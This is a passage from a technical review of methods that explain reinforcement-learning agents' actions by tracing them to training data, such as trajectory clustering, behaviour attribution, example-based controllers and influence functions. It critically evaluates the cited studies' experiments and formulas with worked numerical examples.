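The replication team confirmed that trajectories in the same cluster share a recognisable behaviour in the grid world, but could not validate this for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. Their clusters contained behaviours similar to those in the original paper, but they could not be sure of getting the same clusters again. They also tried other clustering algorithms and other networks for encoding the trajectories. Users see only the labels, not the several thousand segments they summarise, so a cluster without a clear behaviour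 loses most of its value as an explanation even if removing it changes the action.

Some of these failures may be due more to the new code than to the original method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues had only partial code for the grid world and none for the other environments, which they had to build from scratch. Small differences between implementations can change what an agent learns and how its recordings cluster.

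That defence doesn't address the problems in the original tables, which were produced with the original code and agents trained until their performance levelled off. And if rewriting the code is enough to reverse the effect of removing a cluster, the effect is fragile, and a developer who applies the method to a new agent can't know which result to expect.

The other replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* by Feng, Bot and colleagues, was more favourable. They too had code only for the grid world and wrote their own for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. They report that the method was effective in all three environments, both when they repeated the original experiments and when they changed the clustering or ranked the trajectories within a cluster.

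Both teams could run the procedure on all three problems and get explanations from it, but they disagree about how much that proves. The original experiments mostly test whether the steps produce sensible-looking output: clusters with a theme, policies that change when data is removed, and example trajectories that fit the situation. Successful replication shows that this output wasn't a fluke of one laboratory's code. Even after many replications, the experiments would still need the missing comparisons with retraining on unchanged data and with removing random groups of the same size.

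The first of these comparisons is also cheap, at about half an hour for ten HalfCheetah agents with the fast training code.

### What people made of the explanations

Deshmukh and colleagues also asked ten people who fully understood the grid-world task to judge explanations. Each question showed the agent in a cell, the action it took and four trajectories. Two trajectories came from the method, one was random, and one came from a cluster that the rule had not selected. In the first task, participants chose the trajectory that best explained the action, and in the second they marked every trajectory they thought relevant.

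Over three rounds of the first task, participants chose one of the method's trajectories 70% of the time on average. Since two of the four options counted as agreement, someone guessing would score 50%. If each of the ten people answered once per round, 70% is 21 answers out of 30, and someone guessing would get at least that many about 2% of the time. The 2% figure overstates the evidence, because the answers aren't independent. If one trajectory in a question looks especially convincing, most participants will choose it.

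The results of the second task suggest that this happened. On average, nine of the ten participants marked one of the method's two trajectories as relevant, but they rated the other about as highly as a random trajectory.

Deshmukh and colleagues interpret the 70% as good alignment between human understanding and the factors that really drive the agent. They say people failed to identify those factors in the other 30% of cases, and they take this as showing why such tools are necessary. This reading assumes that the method's answers are correct. Both agreement and disagreement with people are then treated as support for using the method, so no result could have counted against it.

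The study measures plausibility, meaning whether people who know the task find a trajectory convincing as a reason for the action. They can be convinced by a trajectory that is irrelevant to what the agent learned, and may dismiss one that influenced it, particularly if it comes from a distant part of the grid. If distant trajectories do influence the agent, people should agree less with a method that correctly identifies them.

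Even the plausibility of the method's explanations is hard to interpret, because the method shows the trajectories that best match the current situation and the random option was not matched this way. People may have preferred the method's trajectories just because they looked more like that situation. A fairer test would apply the same matching to clusters that the rule rejected. If participants chose those trajectories equally often, the retraining would have contributed nothing to their judgement.

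Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the study through interviews and found about 63% agreement. They concluded that people understand the task well but that the evidence does not fully support the original claim. If half of the options again came from the method, 63% is only slightly better than guessing.

Feng and colleagues also ran a larger human study and found that people had more trouble interpreting the explanations in more complex environments. This is a problem for the method because those are the environments where people could use the help. In a small grid, anyone who knows the rules can see that there is lava below the cell and hardly needs to be shown a trajectory that falls into it. When the action is a set of six torques or the screen is a crowded Atari game, a viewer has to work out from a few frames what a recording shows and how it relates to the action.

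## Behaviours, generated rollouts and stored examples as the unit of explanation

A recording is easier to recognise if it shows only one kind of movement. Rishav and colleagues therefore cut recordings where the behaviour changes instead of every 25 steps, and attribute an action to a behaviour such as leaping or falling. They look for the behaviour that the action most resembles instead of retraining the agent without a behaviour. *TREX* keeps the retraining but applies it to recordings of the finished agent. Sun, Hüyük and colleagues (2023), in *Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the search by building an agent that works out each action from a handful of stored examples.

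### Cutting recordings into behaviours

Rishav and colleagues begin with a *VQ-VAE* (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), a network that compresses its input into choices from a fixed list of codes. At each step of a recording, a transformer takes in the current state and action along with the earlier ones and produces a vector $z_t$. The network then replaces that vector with the nearest of its $N$ learned code vectors:

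$$q(z_t) = \arg\min_{c_i} \lVert z_t - c_i \rVert^2.$$

A second transformer predicts the next states from the codes. Training reduces the prediction error plus a penalty for the distance between each vector and its code, and doesn't use the rewards. A 50-step HalfCheetah sequence becomes 50 numbers, each identifying one of 128 codes.

The codes alone make poor explanations. Each vector also reflects the steps before it, so a small difference earlier in the sequence can give the same behaviour a different code, as Rishav and colleagues note. In *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited* (2024), Eaton, Balloch and colleagues examined such codes in agents that play Crafter, a survival game, and found them inconsistent.

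To merge codes into behaviours, Rishav and colleagues build a graph with one node per code. The weight of the link from code $i$ to code $j$ is

$$w_{ij} = \text{Count}(c_i \to c_j) + \lambda \lVert c_i - c_j \rVert^2,$$

where the count is the normalised frequency with which $j$ follows $i$ in the recordings. Spectral clustering then divides the graph into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It does this by computing eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights, which place strongly linked codes close together, and the largest gap between the eigenvalues sets the number of groups.

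They include the distance term to bring similar codes together, but the printed formula has the opposite effect. With their HalfCheetah setting of $\lambda = 0.7$, the term adds 2.8 for two codes a distance of 2 apart, more than any transition frequency can add, but almost nothing for two nearly identical codes. A link that weakens with distance would have the effect they describe, and their code may well use one.

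Finally, they train one imitation model $M_k$ for each behaviour $k$, using only the segments that belong to it. To explain an action $a$ in state $s$, they compare it with the action $\hat a_k$ that each model gives for that state, and choose the behaviour with the smallest error. For the cheetah's six torques this is

$$k^* = \arg\min_k \frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}(a_i - \hat a_{k,i})^2.$$

For discrete actions, cross-entropy measures how well each model's action probabilities match the agent's. It is low when a model gives high probability to the actions the agent favours.

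### Resemblance and removal

Each of these imitation models has trained on only one behaviour, whereas an explanation policy has trained on all the data except one cluster. A small error shows that the behaviour contains similar actions in similar states. It doesn't show that the agent would have acted differently without that behaviour, or that the behaviour was sufficient. Testing sufficiency would require training on the behaviour alone with the agent's own algorithm, which, unlike the imitation models, uses rewards.

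The cheetah on its back (state A) can illustrate how far apart the two tests can be. As before, kicking rolls it onto its belly (state B) and earns nothing, while wriggling earns 1 and leads to a state worth 2. Suppose the recordings fall into three behaviours:

- *Firm kicks*: two recordings in which the cheetah kicks at A, reaches B and lies still.
- *Struggling*: one recording in which it kicks at A, reaches B and lies still, and one in which it wriggles at A.
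- *Getting up*: one recording that starts at B, where the cheetah gets up and runs, which makes B worth 10.

Kicking is again worth 9 and wriggling 2.8, so the agent kicks.

| Behaviour | Chance of kicking at A in its imitation model | Agent's action when retrained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Firm kicks | 100% | kick |
| Struggling | 50% | kick |
| Getting up | arbitrary, say 30% | wriggle |

The resemblance test selects "firm kicks", but the agent still kicks when those are removed, because "struggling" also contains a kick that leads to B. Only removing "getting up" changes the action. The test could select "getting up" only by luck, because the imitation model for that behaviour had no training examples of a cheetah on its back, so its output at A is a guess.

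The resemblance test also works badly for experiences that taught the agent what to avoid. The driving agent's choice to brake and steer left at a junction depended on a single earlier drive that went straight on and left the road. A model that imitated that drive would go straight on, so its action would not match the agent's well.

The two tests should agree more often if the agent itself learned by imitation, since such an agent copies actions recorded in similar states. They can still disagree when several behaviours contain the same action.

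Resemblance is the right test for some other purposes, such as separating trajectories that came from different policies. Wang, Du and Hu (2026) do this in *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training several imitation policies, assigning each trajectory to the policy most likely to generate it, and repeating. For this purpose, the relevant measure is how well a policy reproduces a trajectory. The label "leaping forward" may also be enough for a user who only wants a name for what the cheetah is doing.

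### Tests of behaviour attribution

The first version of the paper by Rishav and colleagues, from March 2025, covers HalfCheetah, Seaquest and a small grid with lava and two goals. The method found ten behaviours in each of the first two environments and twelve in the grid. Some have informative labels, such as "falling with recovery", "filling oxygen" and "crossing lava", but three of the ten Seaquest behaviours share the label "exploration variety", and seven of the twelve in the grid are some form of exploration or a "transition stage". Rishav and colleagues attribute this to recordings from half-trained agents, which still explore a lot. That is plausible, but a developer learns little from being told that an action came from exploration.

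The labels are also uncertain. Rishav and colleagues describe HalfCheetah's cluster 1 as running on the front legs in one passage and on the hind legs in another. They acknowledge that it is sometimes hard to tell by eye what a cluster represents.

Their ablations concern the clusters rather than the attributions. In the grid, they tried 16, 32, 64 and 128 codes and settled on 16, because adding codes barely changed the prediction error and left a smaller share of them in use. They then varied $\lambda$ and kept the values that gave clusters people could interpret (0.4 for the grid, 0.6 for Seaquest and 0.7 for HalfCheetah). This is reasonable if the aim is readable output. But the clusters' readability is then partly a result of the tuning, and isn't independent evidence that the agent's training data divides up this way.

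They report that the attributions are highly accurate, but give examples instead of accuracy figures. In one, an action by a cheetah running on its hind legs is attributed to the behaviour "running on hind legs". A model trained on hind-leg running would be expected to reproduce such an action, and a viewer could have made the same attribution by looking at the frames.

In the published version, Rishav and colleagues tested their method in four environments and reported better fidelity, human preference and cluster coherence than methods that attribute actions to whole trajectories. Better coherence and human preference would make the explanations easier to use. Better fidelity would support the claim that the chosen behaviour caused the action only if fidelity was measured by retraining the agent without that behaviour. Training the HalfCheetah agent ten more times, leaving out a different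 behaviour each time, would show how often the behaviour that best matches an action is also the one whose removal changes that action most.

### Removing parts of what a trained agent does

*TREX* explains agents that pursue several objectives at once. A user gives the agent a preference, such as (0.75, 0.25) for a cheetah that should weight speed three times as heavily as saving energy. *TREX* tries to identify which behaviours produce the resulting balance between objectives.

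The pipeline starts from an expert agent, a *Decision Transformer*, which is a sequence model that learns to predict recorded actions given target returns. For each preference, the researchers recorded 25 new episodes of the expert, each up to 500 steps long, with a random action 5% of the time. These recordings are *rollouts*, so they show what the trained agent does rather than what it learned from. The researchers cut them into slightly overlapping 20-step segments, averaged the outputs of the expert's own transformer to get an embedding for each segment, and grouped the embeddings with k-means.

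They then trained a smaller Decision Transformer on all the segments, as a stand-in for the expert, and another one without each cluster in turn. If $R^i_k$ is the stand-in's return for objective $i$ and $R^i_c$ is the return without cluster $c$, the relative change is

$$\Delta R^i = \frac{R^i_k - R^i_c}{R^i_k},$$

so a positive value means that the removal lowered the return. The square root of the summed squares of these changes measures the total effect. A second score should pick out removals that help one objective at the expense of the other. The paper prints it as

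$$\left| w_1 \Delta R^1 - w_2 \Delta R^1 \right|,$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the user's preferences. Both terms contain the change for objective 1, so with equal preferences this score would always be zero. The published scores are not zero, and the second term was presumably meant to contain $\Delta R^2$. With that correction, the formula reproduces all the scores for Swimmer, a chain of links that moves through a fluid, and seven of the nine for Ant, a four-legged robot. The HalfCheetah scores come out right only if the weights are dropped as well, which doubles them when preferences are equal. Comparing scores between robots is therefore misleading. At equal preferences, HalfCheetah's highest score is 0.488 and Swimmer's is 0.363, but on the same scale HalfCheetah's would be 0.244.

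The HalfCheetah results for equal preferences show the clearest trade-offs:

| Stand-in trained on | Speed return | Energy-saving return | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all segments | 1,781 | 2,129 | – |
| all but cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) | 0.488 |
| all but cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) | 0.297 |
| all but cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) | 0.394 |

According to the researchers, segments from cluster 0 show small, slow hops, while those from clusters 1 and 2 show longer, faster strides. This fits the results for clusters 0 and 2, since the cheetah ran faster when trained without the slow hops and slower when trained without the fast strides of cluster 2. Cluster 1 is harder to explain, because removing its fast strides also raised the speed. In their discussion, the researchers contradict their result for cluster 0. They write that removing it saved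 energy and reduced speed, and take this as confirmation that its segments drive the agent's speed.

With equal weights, removing either cluster 0 or cluster 1 also improved the stand-in at its task, raising its average return from 1,955 to about 2,100. Either the stand-in learned poorly from the full data, or returns vary a lot between training runs. The table doesn't include repeated runs, so we can't tell which. At a preference of (0.75, 0.25), none of the six removals changed either return by more than 5%.

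The differences between the stand-in and the expert also matter. For Swimmer at a preference of (0.25, 0.75), the expert has a speed return of 51.3 and the stand-in 69.8. Removing the highest-scoring behaviour lowers the stand-in's return to 50.3, so replacing the expert with a smaller model changes the speed return about as much as this removal does. The researchers list the mismatch as a limitation and hope to train stand-ins that copy the expert more closely.

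Even a perfect stand-in would not show where the expert's behaviour came from. The expert learned from D4MORL, a public collection of recordings for agents with several objectives, and *TREX* removes nothing from that collection. Suppose the expert takes small hops because long leaps in D4MORL often ended in a fall. The expert would then rarely fall, so its rollouts would contain little trace of the experience that shaped it. Tracing the hops to their origin would require clustering D4MORL and retraining the expert without each cluster in turn.

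The results describe how different parts of the expert's behaviour contribute to its objectives, which can be useful to someone who has a trained agent but no access to its training data. Averaging the speed and energy use recorded in each cluster gives part of this description without any retraining. The stand-ins also indicate what an agent would do instead if it lacked a cluster's examples.

### Choosing actions from stored examples

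Sun and colleagues make stored examples part of the controller. To choose an action, their agent estimates the value of several possible actions, each as a weighted average of the returns in a few stored examples. Readers can trace an estimate by looking up those examples and their weights.

The controller needs a measure of similarity to find suitable recordings. Sun and colleagues train a network that turns an observation, a possible action and the history so far into a vector $b$, which they call a *belief*. The network's last layer predicts the return as a linear function of $b$. Training adjusts this layer and the part of the network that produces $b$ until the predictions match the recorded returns. Recordings therefore get similar vectors if the network has learned to treat them alike when predicting reward.

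For each possible action, the controller looks for stored examples whose vectors surround the action's own vector $b_t$. Among the sets that do, it takes the one that encloses the smallest volume, using at most one more example than $b$ has entries. It then finds weights $w^c$, none of them negative and adding up to 1, for which

$$b_t \approx \sum_c w^c b^c, \qquad \text{and estimates} \qquad \hat v = \sum_c w^c v^c,$$

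where $v^c$ is the return recorded with example $c$. Because the predicted return is linear in $b$, the weights that reproduce the vector also carry over to the value.

Suppose the vectors have two entries and the action's vector is (1, 2). Three stored examples at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) surround it, with returns of 8, 4 and 10. The weights that reproduce (1, 2) are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the estimate is 2 + 1 + 5 = 8. A user can see that half the weight is on the example that returned 10.

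Some actions have vectors that no set of examples surrounds. The controller then uses the closest point it can reach, and the remaining distance, called the *residual*, measures how far it is extrapolating. Sun and colleagues prove that the error from this step, measured against the network's own prediction, is at most proportional to the residual. That prediction may still be wrong about the return. In most experiments on their main test, the controller draws 100 actions at random, discards the half with the largest residuals and picks the remaining action with the highest estimate.

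That test uses a pendulum whose dynamics vary between recordings, to imitate patients who respond differently to the same treatment. The controller's average returns were −1.39, −1.25 and −0.60 with 100,000, 300,000 and 600,000 recorded steps, where higher is better. The best conventional method, which plans with a learned model of the pendulum, got −1.50, −1.34 and −1.41. Controllers that copied the nearest recorded examples never did better than −500, well below the average return in the recordings, so looking up examples is apparently not enough without a good measure of similarity.

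The residual filter matters as much. With 300,000 steps, keeping half of the actions gave −1.25, but keeping 90% gave −503 and keeping all gave −853. Like the offline critics described earlier, the controller performs very badly if it relies on estimates for actions that the data don't support. The filter keeps a fixed share of the actions, so the controller still acts even in a state unlike any it has stored, although large residuals would be a warning.

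Sun and colleagues also built a maze in which no recorded trajectory leads all the way from the start to the goal. Four agents supplied 250 trajectories each. Two agents travelled from the start to different halfway points, and the other two travelled from those points to the goal. The controller reached the goal by combining their trajectories, and its examples switched from one agent's trajectories to another's along the way. When Sun and colleagues reduced the share of trajectories from the agent that used the upper route, the controller took the lower route more often and still usually reached the goal. This is better evidence than a match in appearance, because changing the data changed the behaviour.

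The last experiment uses hospital records of more than 6,000 patients. A version of the controller that imitates clinicians was about as accurate as a neural network at deciding whether to use an oxygen device. Accuracy here means agreement with the clinicians' choices, so the result doesn't show whether patients would have done better.

An estimate is exactly the weighted average of its examples, but other data also influence the action. The network that defines similarity was trained on the whole dataset, so a recording that is not among the examples can still affect which ones are selected. For harder tasks, Sun and colleagues suggest replacing the recorded return with a learned action value, which brings in still more data. The controller also chose its action over up to 49 others, each with its own examples, so a full explanation would include the examples that made those alternatives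 look worse.

If one of the examples is deleted, a similar one may take its place and leave the action unchanged. A developer can test this without training by holding the network fixed, deleting examples and rerunning the controller, much as Irfan and colleagues replayed their car's log. The result would be exact for deletions from the stored examples, but it would not include the effect of those recordings on the network.

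None of this explains an agent that already exists. An ordinary HalfCheetah policy computes its torques from its weights, without looking up examples. Building Sun and colleagues' controller from the same recordings would create a second agent. If that agent chose different torques, its examples would explain the wrong action. Even if it chose the same torques, its examples might not show why the original policy chose them.

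A developer could instead apply the decomposition to the existing agent's critic, whose last layer is usually linear too. For any action, this would give a set of recorded steps whose vectors combine to match that action's vector. This is another test of resemblance, because it finds steps that the critic represents in a similar way. It would not show whether the critic would have learned a different value if those steps had been removed from its training data.

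## Estimating a removal from the trained agent

Most of the methods so far retrain the agent or look for recorded trajectories that resemble its behaviour. An influence function uses derivatives of the trained network to predict the result of retraining. If the prediction were accurate, a developer could train the cheetah once and then calculate how its torques would change if any chosen set of trajectories were removed from the training data. The prediction is well founded for a model whose training has minimised a single loss, but much less so for an actor and a critic that train each other.

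### From a removed loss to a changed action

Suppose training has found the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ trajectories,

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\theta).$$

For an agent that learns by imitation, $\ell_i$ measures how far the policy's actions are from those recorded in trajectory $i$. Removing a set $S$ takes its losses out of the sum, so the retrained weights $\theta_S$ minimise what remains. The gradient is zero at a minimum, which gives

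$$\nabla R(\theta_S) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_S) = 0.$$

Let $\Delta = \theta_S - \hat\theta$ be the change in the weights. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$, the first term is about $H\Delta$ for a small change, where the *Hessian* $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. The sum in the second term is about $g_S + H_S\Delta$, where $g_S$ adds up the removed trajectories' gradients at $\hat\theta$ and $H_S$ adds up their Hessians. Rearranging gives

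$$\left(H - \tfrac{1}{n}H_S\right)\Delta \approx \tfrac{1}{n}\, g_S.$$

If $S$ is a small part of the data, $H_S/n$ is usually small compared with $H$. The influence function ignores it, which leaves

$$\Delta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_S, \qquad \pi_{\theta_S}(s) - \pi_{\hat\theta}(s) \approx \nabla_\theta \pi(s)^\top\, \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} g_S.$$

The second formula predicts the new action in state $s$ by multiplying the change in the weights by the derivative of the action. Because $g_S$ is a sum, a program can compute one number per trajectory (or six, for six torques) and predict the effect of removing any set of trajectories by adding up their numbers.

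The formula also covers editing a trajectory instead of removing it, for example by deleting a penalty. It then uses the difference between the trajectory's gradients before and after the edit. Yang and colleagues use an extended influence function for such changes in their work on relabelling.

### A policy with one weight

Suppose the policy gives a torque of $\theta x$ when the body's tilt is $x$, and we train it to imitate four one-step trajectories. Two have a tilt of 1 and a torque of 0.2, and two have a tilt of 2 and a torque of 0.9. With the loss $\frac{1}{2}(\theta x - a)^2$, where $a$ is the trajectory's torque, the best fit is $\theta = 0.4$, so the policy gives a torque of 0.8 at a tilt of 2.

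Here $H$ is the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5. Each trajectory with a tilt of 2 has a gradient of 2 × (0.8 − 0.9) = −0.2. Removing one should therefore change $\theta$ by ¼ × (−0.2)/2.5 = −0.02, and the torque at a tilt of 2 by 2 × (−0.02) = −0.04.

| Removed | Predicted torque at tilt 2 | Torque after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| one with tilt 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| both with tilt 1 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
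| one with tilt 2 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| both with tilt 2 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The predictions all have the right direction, but the last is far off in size. The two trajectories with a tilt of 2 supply 80% of the Hessian $H$, and the influence function omits this term. Including it gives exactly 0.40 here, because the loss is quadratic.

More data makes the estimate more accurate only if the removed trajectories become a smaller share of the total. With 500 copies of each kind, the estimate for removing one trajectory is off by less than 0.2%. But the estimate for removing all 500 copies of one kind with a tilt of 2 is still 0.72, while the true value is still 0.40. Influence functions are therefore best suited to removing single trajectories or small random groups, and worst suited to removing every recording of one behaviour, as the cluster method does.

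Real networks also need a shortcut for the Hessian. A HalfCheetah policy with two hidden layers of 256 units has about 72,000 weights, so its Hessian has over five billion entries. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses TRAK for robot policies. TRAK projects every gradient onto 4,000 random directions, which roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, and replaces the Hessian with an approximation built from first derivatives. TRAK can also average over several independently trained models, but *CUPID* uses only one to save compute.

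### Adding up the training steps

TracIn, a method from 2020, needs no Hessian. *RL-IF* (2026), which develops influence estimates for agents that collect their own data, describes TracIn as tracing how gradients align during training. A training step on trajectory $i$ moves the weights against its gradient, which changes any output $f$ by an amount proportional to the product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products. With step size $\eta_t$ and $b$ trajectories in each batch, its estimate of the effect of removing trajectory $i$ is

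$$\sum_{t\,:\,i \in \text{batch } t} \frac{\eta_t}{b}\, \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t).$$

This sum leaves out how later training steps respond to the removal. In the example, suppose training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 and uses all four trajectories at every step. Each step then undoes a quarter of any earlier displacement, because training moves $\theta$ back towards 0.4, but TracIn adds up the displacements without this reduction. Its estimate therefore keeps growing after the policy has stopped changing. If one trajectory with a tilt of 2 is removed, TracIn predicts that the torque will fall by 0.52 after 20 steps and by 1.32 after 100, although the true fall settles at 0.07. TracIn may still rank trajectories usefully, but a developer can't use its totals to judge when a set is large enough to change the action.

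### Scoring the estimates against retraining

Researchers usually score such estimates with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, give a formal definition. Draw many random sets $S$, each containing a fixed share of the training data, and retrain without each one. For an output $f$, compare the predicted changes with the true ones:

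$$\text{LDS} = \rho_S\big(\hat\Delta_f(S),\, \Delta_f(S)\big),$$

where $\rho_S$ is the Spearman rank correlation over the random sets. The published score averages this over many outputs. A score of 1 means that the predictions put the sets in the right order, and 0 means that they are no better than guesses.

This test would be practical for HalfCheetah. Retraining a hundred times, each time leaving out a random set of ten trajectories, would take about five hours with the fast code, and the same hundred agents would provide the true changes for every state.

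However, a high LDS doesn't guarantee good leave-out sets. It doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, so a method that always predicted a fifth of the true change would score a perfect 1. It is also computed on random sets, which in a large dataset seldom contain all the recordings of any one behaviour. Someone looking for a leave-out set picks trajectories because they push the action in the same direction. These trajectories are likely to be similar to each other, and the errors are largest for such sets.

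Older methods often fail even the easier test. Chen and colleagues write that the scalable ones have often matched retraining poorly in neural networks. One possible reason, cited in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, is that practical influence calculations often approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining.

### From a ranking to a candidate set

Yang and colleagues used influence estimates to search for the smallest set of training texts whose removal changes a classifier's predicted label. Their simpler algorithm estimates how much removing each text would change the predicted probability. It sorts the texts by how far their removal would push the probability towards the other label, then adds up the estimates from the top until the total is enough to cross the classification threshold. If the total is never enough, it returns no set.

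Their better algorithm starts from that candidate set. It approximates the classifier trained without those texts, recomputes their influences using that classifier, and looks for a smaller set among them. It repeats this until the set stops shrinking, which takes 2.3 passes on average. For film reviews represented by word counts, this reduced the average set size from 247 reviews to 151. For student essays represented by features from the language model BERT, it reduced the average from 484 essays to 135.

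They then retrained without the chosen texts to see whether the label changed. With word counts for film reviews, the search returned a set for 78% of test reviews, and nearly all of these sets changed the label when removed. With BERT features for tweets, it returned a set for 90% of test tweets, but the label changed for only 68% of test tweets, so about a quarter of the sets failed. The classifiers were regularised logistic regressions, which have a smooth loss with one minimum. The method would probably work less well on a neural network agent.

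Adding up the effects of single removals can also miss a set of trajectories, as the policy with one weight shows. Suppose we want to know which trajectories keep the torque at a tilt of 2 above 0.7. The estimates for the two trajectories with that tilt add up to a fall from 0.80 to 0.72, and removing either of the others would raise the torque, so the search finds no set. But removing both trajectories with a tilt of 2 actually lowers the torque to 0.40.

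For the cheetah, the search also needs a suitable number to predict. One option is to predict the change in all six torques and then measure its length. Another is to choose a contrast action and rank trajectories by how far their removal moves the torques towards it. The contrast action makes the search simpler, because the estimates are single numbers that a program can sort and add. Predicting the squared distance from the original torques directly would not work, because its derivative is zero at those torques, so every trajectory would get an influence of zero.

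Any set found this way is only a candidate until retraining, with the same-data control, confirms it. This works well because the estimates are only needed to pick out a few sets worth testing.

### What breaks with an actor and a critic

Agia and colleagues state that their influence formula requires the trained weights to minimise the training loss, the loss to be twice differentiable, and its Hessian to be positive definite, which means that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Neural networks rarely meet these conditions exactly, and an offline actor-critic agent has further problems.

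An actor-critic agent has two losses, and the actor learns about rewards only through the critic. If a developer applied the influence function to the actor's loss and held the critic fixed, the estimate would miss everything the policy learned from rewards. The estimated influence of a trajectory in which the cheetah gets up would come only from the trajectory's states.

Applying the formula to the critic's loss doesn't solve this if the targets are fixed. In the earlier example, kicking in state A (on its back) leads to state B (on its belly), and the cheetah can get up from B and run. Suppose the dataset has three recordings of getting up from B, with returns of 12, 9 and 9, so that B is worth 10 and kicking at A is worth 9. Without the return of 12, B is worth 9 and kicking at A is worth 8.1. The influence function predicts that the value of B will fall by 0.67, compared with a true fall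 of 1. But it predicts no change in the value of kicking at A, because it treats the target for that action as a constant. If the target can change with the critic, the predicted fall is 0.6, compared with a true fall of 0.9.

There is a way to include both networks and the moving targets. Put the weights of the actor and the critic into one long list $\psi$, and let $u(\psi)$ be the average direction in which the data push them. If training comes to rest where $u = 0$, the same derivation gives

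$$\Delta\psi \approx \frac{1}{n} J^{-1} u_S,$$

where $u_S$ adds up the pushes from the removed trajectories and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $u$. Unlike a Hessian, $J$ generally isn't symmetric, so shortcuts designed for Hessians may not work. More seriously, training may never come to rest. It stops after a set number of updates, and by then the critic's estimates may still be drifting, especially for actions that the data don't contain.

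The formula fails in a different way when the critic fits the data perfectly. In the original version of the example, only one trajectory shows the cheetah getting up from B, and the critic matches every target exactly. Every gradient is then zero, so the formula predicts that removing any trajectory will have no effect. But removing the trajectory that shows the cheetah getting up makes the agent wriggle instead of kick. A critic would rarely fit real data this well, but the formula can still underestimate the effect of removing a rare trajectory that the network has learned thoroughly.

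There seem to be no published influence estimates for the actions of offline actor-critic agents. The closest work is the search by Gottesman and colleagues, mentioned earlier, for recorded steps that sway an estimate of a policy's value. Their problem is much easier because removing a step does not change the policy under evaluation, so there is no actor to retrain. But a step could greatly change a policy's estimated value without changing what an agent trained on the data would do. And if two actions have nearly equal values, a step with a tiny effect on the overall estimate could determine which one the agent takes.

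### Robot policies that learn by imitation

Imitation avoids the coupled losses, so it has been the natural setting for trying influence functions on control policies. In *CUPID*, Agia and colleagues trained robot arms to copy human operators and asked which trajectories helped or harmed the result. Their basic quantity is the *action influence*, which measures how a recorded state and action affect the probability of the robot's action in a test state. Its formula is the one derived above, except that the logarithm of that probability replaces the torque, and the sign is reversed because action influence describes giving a recording more weight.

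To score a whole training trajectory, they ran the trained policy many times. If a run succeeded, they added the trajectory's influences on all the run's actions, and if it failed, they subtracted them. The average over runs estimates how the trajectory affects the policy's success. They removed the trajectories with the lowest scores and retrained. In a separate test, they used the scores to choose new trajectories to add.

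One task, taking a book off a shelf, shows how useful such an answer can be. The robot can pull the book out horizontally if it stands alone, but has to pull vertically if another book lies on top, so that the upper book doesn't fall. The training data had 60 trajectories with the book alone, all with a white background. It also had 60 with a stacked book, 20 with a white background and 40 with a dark one. When tested with a white background, the policy often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and it succeeded in 11 of 25 attempts.

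The scores identified horizontal pulls with a white background as the harmful trajectories. After Agia and colleagues rebalanced the data accordingly, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 attempts. A competing method, which compared the states in successful and failed runs, seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book. The book was present when the robot failed but didn't cause it to choose the wrong pull.

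In another task, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf. Of 120 trajectories, 80 slid the box and 40 picked it up and placed it. The policy learned only to slide. After the researchers changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, it failed every time, so the method had only failures to work from. Curating the data with the scores raised the policy's success rate to between 84% and 88%.

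The value of removing data varied across simulated tasks with 300 trajectories each. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough for the best performance. For a harder task, fitting a part, removing almost any trajectory made the policy worse. For a two-arm task, a version of the method that also scored trajectory quality used less than a third of the data and beat the published policy.

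These results are good evidence that the scores can improve a dataset, because the researchers retrained and counted successes. They are weaker evidence about what influenced any single action, because each score adds up influences over many actions in 25 to 100 runs, and large errors in individual influences could cancel out. Data chosen with a small policy also improved a much larger pretrained one, which suggests that some trajectories were bad for almost any policy. A method could find such trajectories without explaining why a particular policy acted as it did.

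Agia and colleagues also adapted the formula to *diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. The probability of an action is hard to compute for such a policy, so they first used the policy's training loss instead. The recordings with the highest estimated influence rarely resembled the test situation, and they took this as a sign that the approximation worked poorly. They switched to the squared size of the network's output, which has better predicted the effects of removing training data from image generators. Those results are a reasonable justification for the switch, but the lack of resemblance is weak evidence because, as explained earlier, resemblance is a poor guide to influence.

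Estimating the scores for a full dataset took about as much compute as training the policy. At a similar ratio, it would take a few minutes with the fast HalfCheetah code. The researchers acknowledge that their method ignores interactions between the trajectories it selects, which can limit its gains for large sets.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) compute the derivative without assuming that training has reached a minimum. They give every training example a weight, normally 1, and treat the whole training run as a function of those weights. Each update computes new network parameters from the old ones, so they can use the chain rule to trace the effect of an example's weight through every later update. They also fix the initial parameters and the order of the batches, so that the same example weights always produce the same model.

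For the policy with one weight, this adds up the same pushes as TracIn but shrinks each by a quarter at every later step. After 100 steps, the predicted fall in torque from removing one trajectory with a tilt of 2 is 0.04, which matches the influence function. If training stopped earlier, the derivative would describe the policy at that point instead of at a minimum that training never reached.

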